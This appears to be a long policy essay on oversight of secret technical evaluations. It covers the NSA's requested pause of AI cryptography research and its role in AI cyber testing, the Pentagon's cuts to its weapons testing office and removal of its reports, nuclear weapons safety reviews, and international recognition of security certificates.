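The warning followed months of private talks. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

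The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had also paused. Its sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google's research had effectively stopped in November. None of this is official. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied.

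The NSA is also considering lasting restrictions, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News. Researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

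The legal basis for classifying such research is also uncertain, because the government may not own or control a theorem that a company's model proves at the company's expense. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees what and when, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". His support is notable because OpenAI would have to follow the rules, but the company also has reason to stay on good terms with officials who can delay its models.

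Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this argument. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and researchers. She agrees that people who find a flaw in a working system should disclose it carefully and allow time for repairs. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself, because ciphers earn trust by surviving attacks, and neither a country nor a few companies can keep mathematics to themselves. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their statement the next day.

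The history of DES gives Goldwasser's argument some support. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years before academics published it, whereas two companies seem to have found the new weaknesses within months of each other. Other companies with similar models could probably find them too. Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the pause could use up much of the American lead in this field.

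A short delay could still be valuable if people used it to replace vulnerable ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the deadline for doing so in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. But keeping a known attack secret is enough to provide that delay. Pausing the search for further attacks mainly reduces the number of secrets that someone could steal, and it also prevents defenders from learning how much they need to replace.

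### An agency that both uses and judges AI hacking tools

The NSA now has a similar double role in testing AI. It leads the classified cyber evaluations under Executive Order 14409, and its director may also decide which models count as covered. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the NSA has reason to warn about it but might also want to use it.

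Suppose such a model finds a flaw in widely used software during a government test. The agency could have the maker repair the flaw, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian considers tilted in favour of secrecy. The NSA might likewise ask a developer to delay a model because the public isn't ready for it or because the agency wants to use it first. The developer would receive the same request either way. There is no public evidence that the NSA has abused its role in this way.

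As a remedy, NIST's advisers proposed in 2014 that the NSA advise and a civilian agency with its own experts decide. Executive Order 14409 does the opposite for AI cyber tests, giving NIST only the advisory role.

The main argument for this arrangement is that nobody else can do the work. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. It has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and knows from its own operations how real attackers behave. DES also supports the argument, because an evaluator in the 1970s could not have recognised what made the S-boxes good without access to secret research.

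The argument is weaker now that so much expertise has moved to private companies. Either the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found and had left the public relying on flawed encryption, or it did not know and AI companies had overtaken it in its own speciality. Britain has also used an intelligence agency's knowledge without giving the agency the final say. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of Zero Energy, but the AI Security Institute ran the tests and published the results.

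A civilian agency would need years to hire enough experts, so the NSA will probably have to run the most difficult American tests for now. But the NSA doesn't also have to set the threshold or decide what the public learns.

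## The Pentagon's independent weapons testers and their public reports

The NSA may want to use the hacking tools it evaluates. In 1983 Congress tried to prevent a similar conflict of interest in weapons testing by creating a testing office inside the Defense Department that is independent of the officials who buy the weapons. The office, called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), handles many military secrets, yet for decades the public could read a version of its findings. It has lost most of its staff since May 2025, and in July 2026 it took 25 years of reports off its public website.

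### Why Congress created the office

American troops died in the Vietnam War holding jammed M16 rifles. The military had known about problems with the rifle and its ammunition but rushed to issue it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, later failed its tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, write in a letter that such scandals led the Senate to approve an independent testing office by 91 votes to 5 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

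The office oversees operational tests, in which typical troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. Engineers may have shown that a rifle fires accurately on a range, but an operational test should show whether a tired soldier can keep it working in mud. Computer simulations alone don't count as operational tests. In 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, as Defense News recounts. In these tests, testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it survives.

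### The director's legal powers

The President appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons. The director can demand any of the department's test records, send observers to any operational test, and take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The President can dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why.

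The armed services usually run the tests themselves. For a major weapon, they can't start until the director has approved the plan in writing, and the director decides how many weapons the test requires. The manufacturer's employees can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

A weapons programme pays for its tests out of its own budget, much as manufacturers pay for evaluations under the Common Criteria, but it can't choose a more lenient tester. The testing is less independent in another respect, because the troops who carry it out answer to a military service that may badly want the weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that service leaders have reasons to get weapons into use quickly and without scrutiny.

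After the test, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't decide to begin full production until the Secretary and the congressional defence committees have this report. The U.S. Code requires that the committees get exactly the same text as the Secretary, so officials can add comments but can't soften the findings before Congress sees them.

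The director cannot veto a weapon, as officials pointed out to CNN. The Pentagon may still buy one that failed, but Congress will know about the failure first. The services can also buy a weapon in small batches before the report is ready, and these batches can add up. Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters when the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024.

The director must also send Congress an annual report on all this testing by 31 January. Since 1994, a director who submits a classified report has had to supply an unclassified version as well, but an unclassified document can still be restricted. During the Biden administration, the office planned to mark its reports as controlled unclassified information, which would have taken them out of public view, but dropped the plan after a backlash. In December 2022, Congress added a requirement for a version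 that needs no controls on who may read it.

### Three versions of the F-35's results

The F-35 is the most expensive weapons programme in history, and information about its performance reaches readers at three levels of secrecy.

| Readers | What they may see | F-35 example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared officials and the defence committees | Everything, including classified results | The director's report before full production |
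| People with official access | Controlled unclassified information | A congressional audit in July 2026 |
| Everyone | Unclassified text without restrictions | About seven pages in the March 2026 annual report |

Suppose the testers found that the aircraft's jamming equipment could not hide it from a certain foreign radar. In the classified version of their report, they could name the radar and give the distance at which it detected the aircraft. In a controlled version, they could tell the manufacturer's engineers which component to repair and by when. In the public version, they could still disclose that the jamming equipment had fallen short and that pilots were in more danger than planned. Taxpayers could then question the spending on the equipment without knowing which radar had detected the aircraft.

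The division works only if officials use the middle level sparingly. In July 2026 the Pentagon declared that an entire F-35 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was controlled unclassified information. The public could see only the title, while some lawmakers could read the rest. This had not happened in two decades of yearly F-35 reviews, according to *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Four months earlier, the testing office had listed an F-35 entry in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), so the Pentagon evidently thought then that it could discuss the aircraft in public.

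Some of GAO's details may have been sensitive, but the label "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) is easy to overuse. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, who once worked for a contractor, remembers the general guidance as "when in doubt, mark it as CUI".

In January 2010 Bloomberg reported, citing the public version of the testing office's annual report, that the F-35 programme was far behind its planned test schedule. On 1 February Defense Secretary Robert Gates replaced the general in charge and withheld $614 million from Lockheed Martin. The public report was probably not his main reason, since he also had internal reviews of the programme's cost and schedule. But it gave Congress and reporters an independent account of the delay to compare with what the programme's managers were telling them.

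### Cuts to staff and oversight since May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to shrink immediately. Most of the figures on what followed come from *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit GAO published on 30 June 2026.

The office went from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Twenty of the original posts were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, so the office lost slightly fewer people than the cut in positions suggests. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth also abolished all but one of the office's senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. The senior posts had put the office's staff on a more equal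 footing with the generals and admirals whose programmes they were judging.

The contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that kept the Pentagon's central store of test data. When its work stopped, the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months, even though the director still had a legal right to every test record in the department. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can work on classified programmes.

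GAO counted 265 weapons programmes on the office's oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025. POGO counted a fall from 251 to 152, and its figures probably differ because it compared lists from different dates. Some programmes came off the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the XM7, the Army's new rifle, lost its operational-test oversight. This happened even though a faulty rifle was one of the reasons Congress created the office. The office still oversees the XM7's live-fire testing.

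The services may also be able to avoid the office altogether by using the "middle tier of acquisition", the Pentagon's fast track for developing and fielding weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase that oversight. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could choose the fast track to escape testing requirements. This would be a simple form of scheme gaming, but it is a concern rather than a documented case.

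Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis to support this by May 2026, a year after the order. The staff who remained told GAO that they had too many programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with faults nobody had recorded. They have an interest in a bigger office, so their prediction deserves some caution. But so few people are unlikely to examine 173 programmes as thoroughly as a much larger staff did.

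### The removal of 25 years of reports

On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the links to its annual reports, all unclassified, from its public website. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a summary of a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon said readers would now need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff and some contractors that requires an FBI background check.

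The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered, unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and infrastructure.

Warren and Norcross replied on 12 August with the letter to Hegseth. They accepted that some findings must be classified but argued that Congress had for more than 40 years intended the public to have an unclassified report. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports at once, reverse the staff cuts and explain by 26 August what analysis had led to the removal. Warren also accused Henninger of breaking a promise to be as transparent as possible.

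### Whether harmless facts become dangerous in combination

The Pentagon's argument has some merit. In January 2018, people noticed that a fitness company's map of its users' running routes showed the outlines of military bases, although no single runner had revealed anything important. Similarly, a test report might disclose that a missile's guidance fails in heavy rain, a budget document might show that the repair is three years away, and a local newspaper might report that a certain base has just received the missile. Someone who combined these facts would know where and when to attack.

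AI makes such connections much easier to find. A collection of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for a few analysts to check but manageable for an AI system. Withholding facts also removes a larger share of the pairs than of the facts. If 100 of the 1,000 facts came from the testing office, withholding them would cut the number of facts by 10 percent and the number of pairs by about 19 percent, to 404,550.

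But the same calculation works for any other 100 facts, so it gives officials no way to decide which documents to withhold. It would also justify withholding the Pentagon's budget documents, GAO's audits, transcripts of congressional hearings and the newspaper story about the base. It could even justify withholding every published AI benchmark score, since a criminal might combine the scores to choose the best model for each step of an attack.

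AI is also an odd reason to single out these particular reports. The testing office had already gathered each weapon's main faults into a few pages, and a foreign officer could read the F-35 entry in one short sitting. Any danger from publishing those pages therefore existed long before chatbots. The Pentagon was blunter when it took the same reports offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, then the office's director, later summarised the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", according to the Center for Public Integrity. Christie favoured putting them back online because the law already let the office keep sensitive details in a classified version.

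The Pentagon would do better to ask how much a document adds to what an adversary could work out without it. It could test this by giving an AI system everything already public about a weapon, with and without the draft report, and asking it to list the weapon's weaknesses each time. Cleared experts could then compare the lists and remove the passages that added significantly to them. If the combination was dangerous enough, officials could classify it under the 2009 order, but they would have to be able to describe the damage. The Pentagon has given no sign that it did either of these things before removing 25 years of reports, including those on weapons that have since changed a great deal.

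### Copies and the POGO archive

Removing the reports was unlikely to keep them from foreign governments, whose intelligence services could have downloaded each one in the year it came out. The files also remained available after the links disappeared. On 17 August, 18 days later, POGO found them still on the same Pentagon website, where anyone who knew the address or used a search engine could open them.

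POGO published links to the office's annual reports and oversight lists that it could find. The annual reports were fairly easy to gather because there is only one a year. The office issues its oversight lists at irregular times, so POGO can't be sure that it has them all. A missing list would matter because anyone who wants to know which weapons have lost their independent tester has to compare successive lists.

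Earlier removals had not worked well either. After 2001, reporters could still get the annual report on paper, and private groups posted material from it online. Bloomberg's 2010 story about the F-35 came out while the Pentagon was keeping the report off its website. In 2006 the Pentagon withdrew a critical report on the security of its missile defence system, and the magazine Federal Computer Week posted a copy (Aftergood, 2006, *In the News*).

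The removal of the reports probably most affects people who would look for one once and give up, such as a local reporter, a new congressional aide or a soldier's parent. The Pentagon could keep future reports secret much more effectively, because nobody outside would have a copy to repost. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would appear only on the restricted network.

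### What legal independence did and did not protect

There is no public evidence that anyone has rewritten the office's findings since the cuts began. The office sent its report for 2025 to Congress on 13 March 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), about six weeks after the legal deadline, and the report was available to the public. Carroll Quade, the acting director, wrote in the introduction that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the annual reports had already become much less informative than under earlier directors. If that is right, the office had grown more cautious while its legal protections were still fully in place.

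The law did much less to protect the office's ability to do its work. It said the director must have "sufficient" staff but gave no number, so Hegseth could cut three quarters of the positions without openly defying it. In December 2025 Congress added that the Secretary must request enough money for the office to do its job, and that the director may hire outside research centres. The administration's next budget proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds. Congress also told the director in December 2025 to make sure that testing "supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system", as PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* records. A future Secretary could quote that phrase to a director whose tests were delaying a popular weapon.

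Publication had the weakest protection. POGO argues that removing the reports appears to break federal law, because the Pentagon must post reports that the law requires it to send to Congress. The U.S. Code does require this, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it exempts information that the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. It isn't publicly known whether Hegseth made such a decision. The requirement dates from 2011, so it probably never covered the oldest reports. POGO may still be right about the newer ones, but a court could easily accept the Pentagon's reading of the law.

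Bloomberg reported that Henninger ordered the removal. If so, the office's independence from the weapons buyers could not have prevented it, because a law that lets a director speak freely does not ensure that the director will choose to. Still, the office had firmer legal backing than CAISI did when CAISI's public reports stopped in June.

The next annual report is due on 31 January 2027. Even if the Pentagon does not post it online, the director must give Congress a version that needs no restrictions on who may read it, and any member who receives that version could presumably publish it.

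## Nuclear weapons safety: scientific review inside secrecy

The Pentagon's weapons testers must give Congress a public version of their annual report, but the scientists who judge whether American nuclear weapons are safe and still work can disclose much less. Much of what they know is Restricted Data, a legal category that also limited what Anthropic could publish about its nuclear-related AI tests. Critics therefore usually need a clearance to see the evidence. Cleared critics have found serious faults since the 1970s, but in one case it took them 16 years to get a dangerous missile removed from the runway.

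### The warnings from Sandia

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts, including the electrical systems that arm a weapon. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. In 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium for miles.

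After Thule, the Defense Department required the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components to see how they failed. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity.

By 1972 engineers had designed a safer arming system. Barriers shield the detonation circuit from stray power, and the only path through them is controlled by two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a code from the operator, and the other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight. Each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, so the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This calculation assumes that the links fail independently, which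 is doubtful in a very hot fire. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do.

Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, required the system in all new designs. Sandia's managers were much less willing to change older weapons. They objected that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the work would take money from research.

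In 1974 Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in a letter to General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme. In the letter, reprinted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, Fowler recommended refitting or retiring many of the weapons that aircraft already carried. Peurifoy later recalled "fireworks" in Washington, because officials could no longer plausibly deny that they knew. Over the next 15 years, Sandia's engineers showed their burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 people outside the laboratory.

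They worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile on bombers that stood ready beside runways. A fire during an engine-start drill could have spread plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a loaded B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from its weapons. The missile stayed on alert even after an expert told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl if the flames had reached the weapons.

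### The 1990 testimony and the Drell panel

On 23 May 1990, weapons scientists unanimously advised a Senate subcommittee to take the SRAM-A missile off alert. The Washington Post (1990) reported that this impromptu testimony seemed to surprise the Energy and Defense Departments. A senior Energy Department official agreed with the direction of the advice but wanted to wait before deciding. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert about two weeks later.

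The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. They reported that December in the committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). They put their assessment of individual weapons in a classified section, but the public part named the SRAM-A, criticised older types of aircraft bomb and questioned the design of the Navy's new Trident II missile.

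At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of the stockpile had Sandia's safer arming system, 18 years after its invention. Only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash. Three-dimensional computer calculations, which had become possible only in the previous three years, also showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than their designers had believed.

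### Why the delay lasted 16 years

Secrecy was probably not the main cause of the delay. Thousands of people with access to the evidence had heard the warnings, and two official reviews in the 1980s had endorsed many of them. The Drell panel praised the government for quickly correcting a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells. Those shells were as secret as the SRAM-A, so the government could evidently act quickly on a secret warning when it wanted to.

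The panel blamed the improvement programme's priorities: it had a limited budget and put new weapons first, so older ones stayed in service while the military waited for replacements. Safer designs could also reduce performance. Insensitive explosive contains only about two thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it. To use it on the Trident II, the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, accept perhaps 10 percent less range, or reduce the power of each warhead. In 1983 officials judged the safety benefit too small to justify the loss in performance.

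The people responsible for safety also had reasons not to press safety concerns. A one-star admiral chaired the main safety committee, and some of its members outranked him. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The top nuclear weapons job at the Energy Department had no permanent holder for more than three years.

Secrecy made it easier for officials to put off a decision, since voters and most of Congress could not ask why bombers still carried the missile. Sandia's engineers had argued their case in private for 16 years, and the missile came off alert within weeks of the public testimony. Publicity probably hastened the decision, but the end of the Cold War was also making it easier, and Senator John Glenn had already raised the matter with the Energy Secretary in 1989. Peurifoy was an important source for the Post's articles that spring, so the internal critics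 succeeded partly by going to the press.

The government later resolved most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring the weapons, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. The panel had also recommended "red teams" of experts who had not worked on a weapon and could take a disagreement up to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. In any dispute, the panel wanted the burden of proving the weapon safe to fall on its supporters.

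### The annual assessment of the stockpile

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground in 1992, so scientists have to judge from other evidence whether the weapons still work. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress made it law in 2002. The requirement now appears in the U.S. Code under *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress regarding the condition* of the stockpile. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes a cycle of about 14 months. With the deadlines in current law, it runs as follows:

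1. Technicians take weapons from the stockpile at random, dismantle them and test the parts. If they find a problem that might matter, the laboratories investigate its cause and how many weapons have it.
2. Scientists calculate each weapon's margin, meaning how far it is from failing, and compare this with the uncertainty in the calculation. They check their computer models against records of old nuclear tests.
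3. The laboratories responsible for a weapon write a technical report on it and circulate three to five drafts. Staff at the other laboratories comment.
4. A red team at each laboratory challenges the findings and reports to the director. By law, it must include experts from both of the other laboratories.
5. Each of the three directors sends the Secretaries a separate judgement by 1 December, including whether any problem requires an underground test. The commander of Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, does the same with the help of a separate group of advisers.
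6. The Secretaries send these reports unchanged to the President by 1 February, with their own conclusions. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If that doesn't happen, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees by the end of the month.

Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work. Each has people who could have designed the other's warheads, so its reviewers can recognise doubtful assumptions. The Drell panel thought it extremely important to keep two competing design teams, because even the best computer models of the time relied on "gross approximations". The law now lets the NNSA, which oversees the laboratories, give a team from the rival laboratory all the relevant test data and have it run its own calculations and experiments, but doesn't require the NNSA to do so.

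Once a laboratory director has certified that a warhead meets its military requirements, it stays certified until someone withdraws the certificate or the military retires the weapon. The annual assessment is a separate check of whether the warhead still meets the same standard. The public doesn't see the result because the law requires the whole assessment package to be classified.

### What GAO found

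GAO's auditors found that the process reveals disagreements. In the 2005 cycle, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors disagreed with the military commander about the long-term need for nuclear tests. The summary for the President and Congress included both disputes, which a single agreed report might well have left out.

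The red teams had limited power. Members could interview staff without telling managers, and some were retired and so had less to fear from reporting an unwelcome finding. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or collect data. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the team's findings, while the other two laboratories shared theirs more widely. An engineer at Los Alamos might therefore never have learned that the red team doubted a calculation the engineer was using.

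The assessment also depends on a steady supply of dismantled weapons, and limits at the Pantex plant in Texas had created a backlog. Officials told GAO that they would report an urgent problem immediately instead of waiting for the yearly cycle.

GAO described how the laboratories reach their judgements but did not test whether the judgements were right. The laboratories also depend on the NNSA for money and may benefit if they find that weapons need more work. The NNSA tells them not to use the technical reports to argue for new facilities or upgrades, which suggests it is aware of this incentive.

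### JASON and the age of plutonium

For some questions, the government brings in cleared scientists from outside the laboratories. JASON, a group of mostly academics, has advised the government since 1960 and does most of its work in summer studies. About half of JASON's reports are unclassified, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

One of these questions was how long a plutonium pit lasts. The pit is the core of a weapon's first stage, which has to release enough energy to set off the second. As plutonium decays, it damages its own crystal structure and forms bubbles of helium. If pits wore out quickly, the government would need an expensive factory to replace them. Campaigners at Nuclear Watch New Mexico, who opposed such a factory and had no access to the data, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review by people with security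 clearances. Congress agreed, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico says the review was eventually assigned to JASON.

Earlier estimates had put the minimum life of a pit at roughly 45 to 60 years. In 2006 the NNSA announced that its laboratories had raised this to at least 85 years for most pits. JASON reviewed the laboratories' work and found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the others had known remedies. These findings appear in its unclassified summary, *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007).

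The laboratories had drawn their evidence from records of nuclear tests with pits of various ages, experiments on plutonium, and computer simulations. To study very old plutonium, they added plutonium-238, a faster-decaying form, to samples so that decades of damage accumulated in a few years.

Hemley and colleagues published much of their reasoning. One fear was that radiation would open tiny holes in the metal and make it swell, as happens in nuclear reactors. They reported no sign of this in aged plutonium and gave a theoretical reason not to expect it. A metallurgist without a clearance could assess that argument. Hemley and colleagues also admitted that they didn't know how age affects plutonium's strength under the extreme conditions inside an exploding weapon.

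They even published the method for calculating a lifetime. A weapon starts with a margin M₀ and an uncertainty U₀, and ageing reduces the margin by S each year. It reaches the end of its assessed life, T, when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If scientists know S exactly, then

M₀ − ST = U₀, so T = (M₀ − U₀)/S

A hypothetical warhead has a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 8, and its margin shrinks by 0.05 a year. The margin will equal the uncertainty after 2/0.05, or 40 years, which is the warhead's lifetime. If the yearly loss is itself uncertain by 0.05, adding this uncertainty to the original 8 gives a lifetime of 20 years. Treating the two as independent errors and combining their squares gives 36 years. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with small margins, the answer depends on choices like this one. Outsiders could follow the method but could not repeat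 the calculation for any actual warhead, because the real margins were secret.

The finding still affected policy. According to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*, it significantly reduced the pressure to resume making pits on a large scale.

### The later reviews

JASON's next review was much shorter and less reassuring. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the group's contract, and the NNSA took it over temporarily. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 19*, the work under way for the NNSA included a study of plutonium ageing. JASON's reviewers were outsiders with security clearances, but the group therefore depended on NNSA funding while reviewing the NNSA's own research. There is no evidence that this changed its findings.

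A Senate committee had asked for a study too broad for one summer, so JASON first wrote a letter of about three pages with a classified appendix. The NNSA (2020) sent it to Congress the following April. JASON saw no impending problem but said the laboratories had not "sufficiently prioritized" research on ageing over the previous decade. It also warned that the laboratories' computer models might not be valid for older pits. It urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible", because building the factories and training people would take many years.

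The letter became part of the justification for the NNSA's plan to make 80 pits a year (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). The NNSA had already adopted that plan in 2018.

JASON completed a full study in March 2026. In July the NNSA released the unclassified summary with all of its findings blacked out, citing the exemption for internal deliberations rather than the one for classified information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* noted that the summaries of both earlier reviews had been public. On 7 August the NNSA released the summary's text, but not the full study.

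Readers could then see what the NNSA had withheld. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Scientists had observed some effects since 2010, but these did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. The two pages give no margin or lifetime for any warhead, so it is hard to see what harm publishing them could have done. Their finding was, however, awkward for an agency planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on new pits.

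Critics of the plan have sometimes overstated their case. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) presents it as a remedy for a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist. But JASON recommended setting up pit production because the country "may" need it if ageing causes problems later. It also called some of the statistical analyses of ageing "difficult, and risky" and asked for rigorous external review of them. Outsiders can't tell which analyses it meant, or how much the laboratories' conclusions depend on them.

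### Whether AI has similar substitutes for open science

Rival laboratories, long careers and outsiders with security clearances have made up for some of what nuclear weapons science loses through secrecy. AI has only part of this. Its leading companies are rivals with the expertise to judge each other's models. But Los Alamos and Livermore share a sponsor and test data, whereas an AI company would be reluctant to give its unreleased model to a competitor. The competitor would also gain from finding the model unsafe. The US government could create a rivalry by having a second cleared team repeat the NSA's tests. It has not said publicly that such a team exists.

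Long careers helped because the weapons changed slowly. Peurifoy could press the same complaint from 1973 until he retired in 1991. Drell led the 1990 panel and co-wrote JASON's pit study 16 years later. In 2009, JASON reviewed the programmes that extend warheads' lives. It found no added risk from the changes made so far, but worried that unstable programmes and a worsening work environment were threatening the expertise the work depended on (Lewis, 2009, *JASON LEP Study*). A small group of lifelong specialists may also share the same blind spots.

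AI evaluators can gain experience from testing, but what they learn about a particular model soon goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely in July 2026 and the much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A 14-month assessment begun at Sol's release would still have had almost a year left when Astra appeared. Britain's AI Security Institute had four days to test Astra before its launch.

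Outside experts with security clearances could be brought in to review AI evaluations fairly quickly, since many academics already know how to test models. The government has not named any independent panel that reviews the NSA's benchmarks. A panel modelled on JASON would need secure funding from outside the agency it reviewed, and the right to publish its unclassified findings without that agency's permission.

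AI evaluators have a great advantage over weapons scientists because they can repeat their tests. Weapons scientists have not been able to explode a warhead since 1992 and have to argue from old records, samples and simulations. A second team with access to the AI model and the test network could repeat a hacking test in a few days, for a few hundred dollars a run. It would have to work quickly, because a warning about an AI model may be too late after 16 weeks. Sandia's warning was still useful after 16 years because the same missiles were still on the bombers.

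## How states rely on tests they did not run

A team that has the model can repeat an AI test within days, but a foreign government may not be given the model. It then has to rely on another state's result or go without one. States have faced this problem for decades with secure computers and weapons. Allies check each other's testers and then accept the certificates those testers issue. Rivals expect cheating, so they have designed inspections to answer an agreed question and reveal as little else as possible.

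### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

In May 2000, 13 countries agreed to accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, so that Canada, for example, would not have to retest a firewall that Germany had certified. Under the agreement (Common Criteria, 2000), some members issue certificates, while others only use them and need no laboratories of their own. Cyprus joined as a user in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*).

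The arrangement creates no legal obligations, and its members agree not to take disputes about it to court. If they can't settle a disagreement by negotiation, a member may stop recognising the certificates in question. New members need the consent of all existing members. China and Russia have never joined.

Members check one another's certification bodies rather than repeat their product tests. Before a new body can join, experts from existing members follow it through a real certification, a process called shadow certification. Members then reassess each body about every five years. These checks can show that a body is competent and follows the rules, but they are unlikely to find a flaw in a particular chip. The experts also need a manufacturer's written consent to see its secrets.

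A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws or if the system protects classified information. Protecting such information was the original reason for evaluating computers. The members expected to handle some sensitive government systems through separate agreements.

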